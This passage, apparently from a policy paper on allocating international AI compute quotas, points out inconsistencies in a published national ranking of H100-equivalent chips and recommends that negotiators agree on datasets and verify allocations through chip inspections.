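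Some published rankings are unusable. Voronoi (2025) ranks the Emirates second with more than 23 million H100-equivalents, although Stanford HAI's total for the whole world is 17.1 million. Voronoi also lists about 188,000 chips for the Emirates, so each chip would have to match more than 120 H100s, whereas a B200 matches between two and three. The ranking may include planned sites at their full size. If so, a quota based on it would give the Emirates a large allowance for unbuilt data centers.

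Negotiators should therefore agree on the dataset, the date and a way to correct errors when they choose the rule. They could also recalculate the shares with a second dataset before signing. If this doubled or halved a state's allowance, they would have a good reason to make the first allocation provisional until inspectors had counted the chips.
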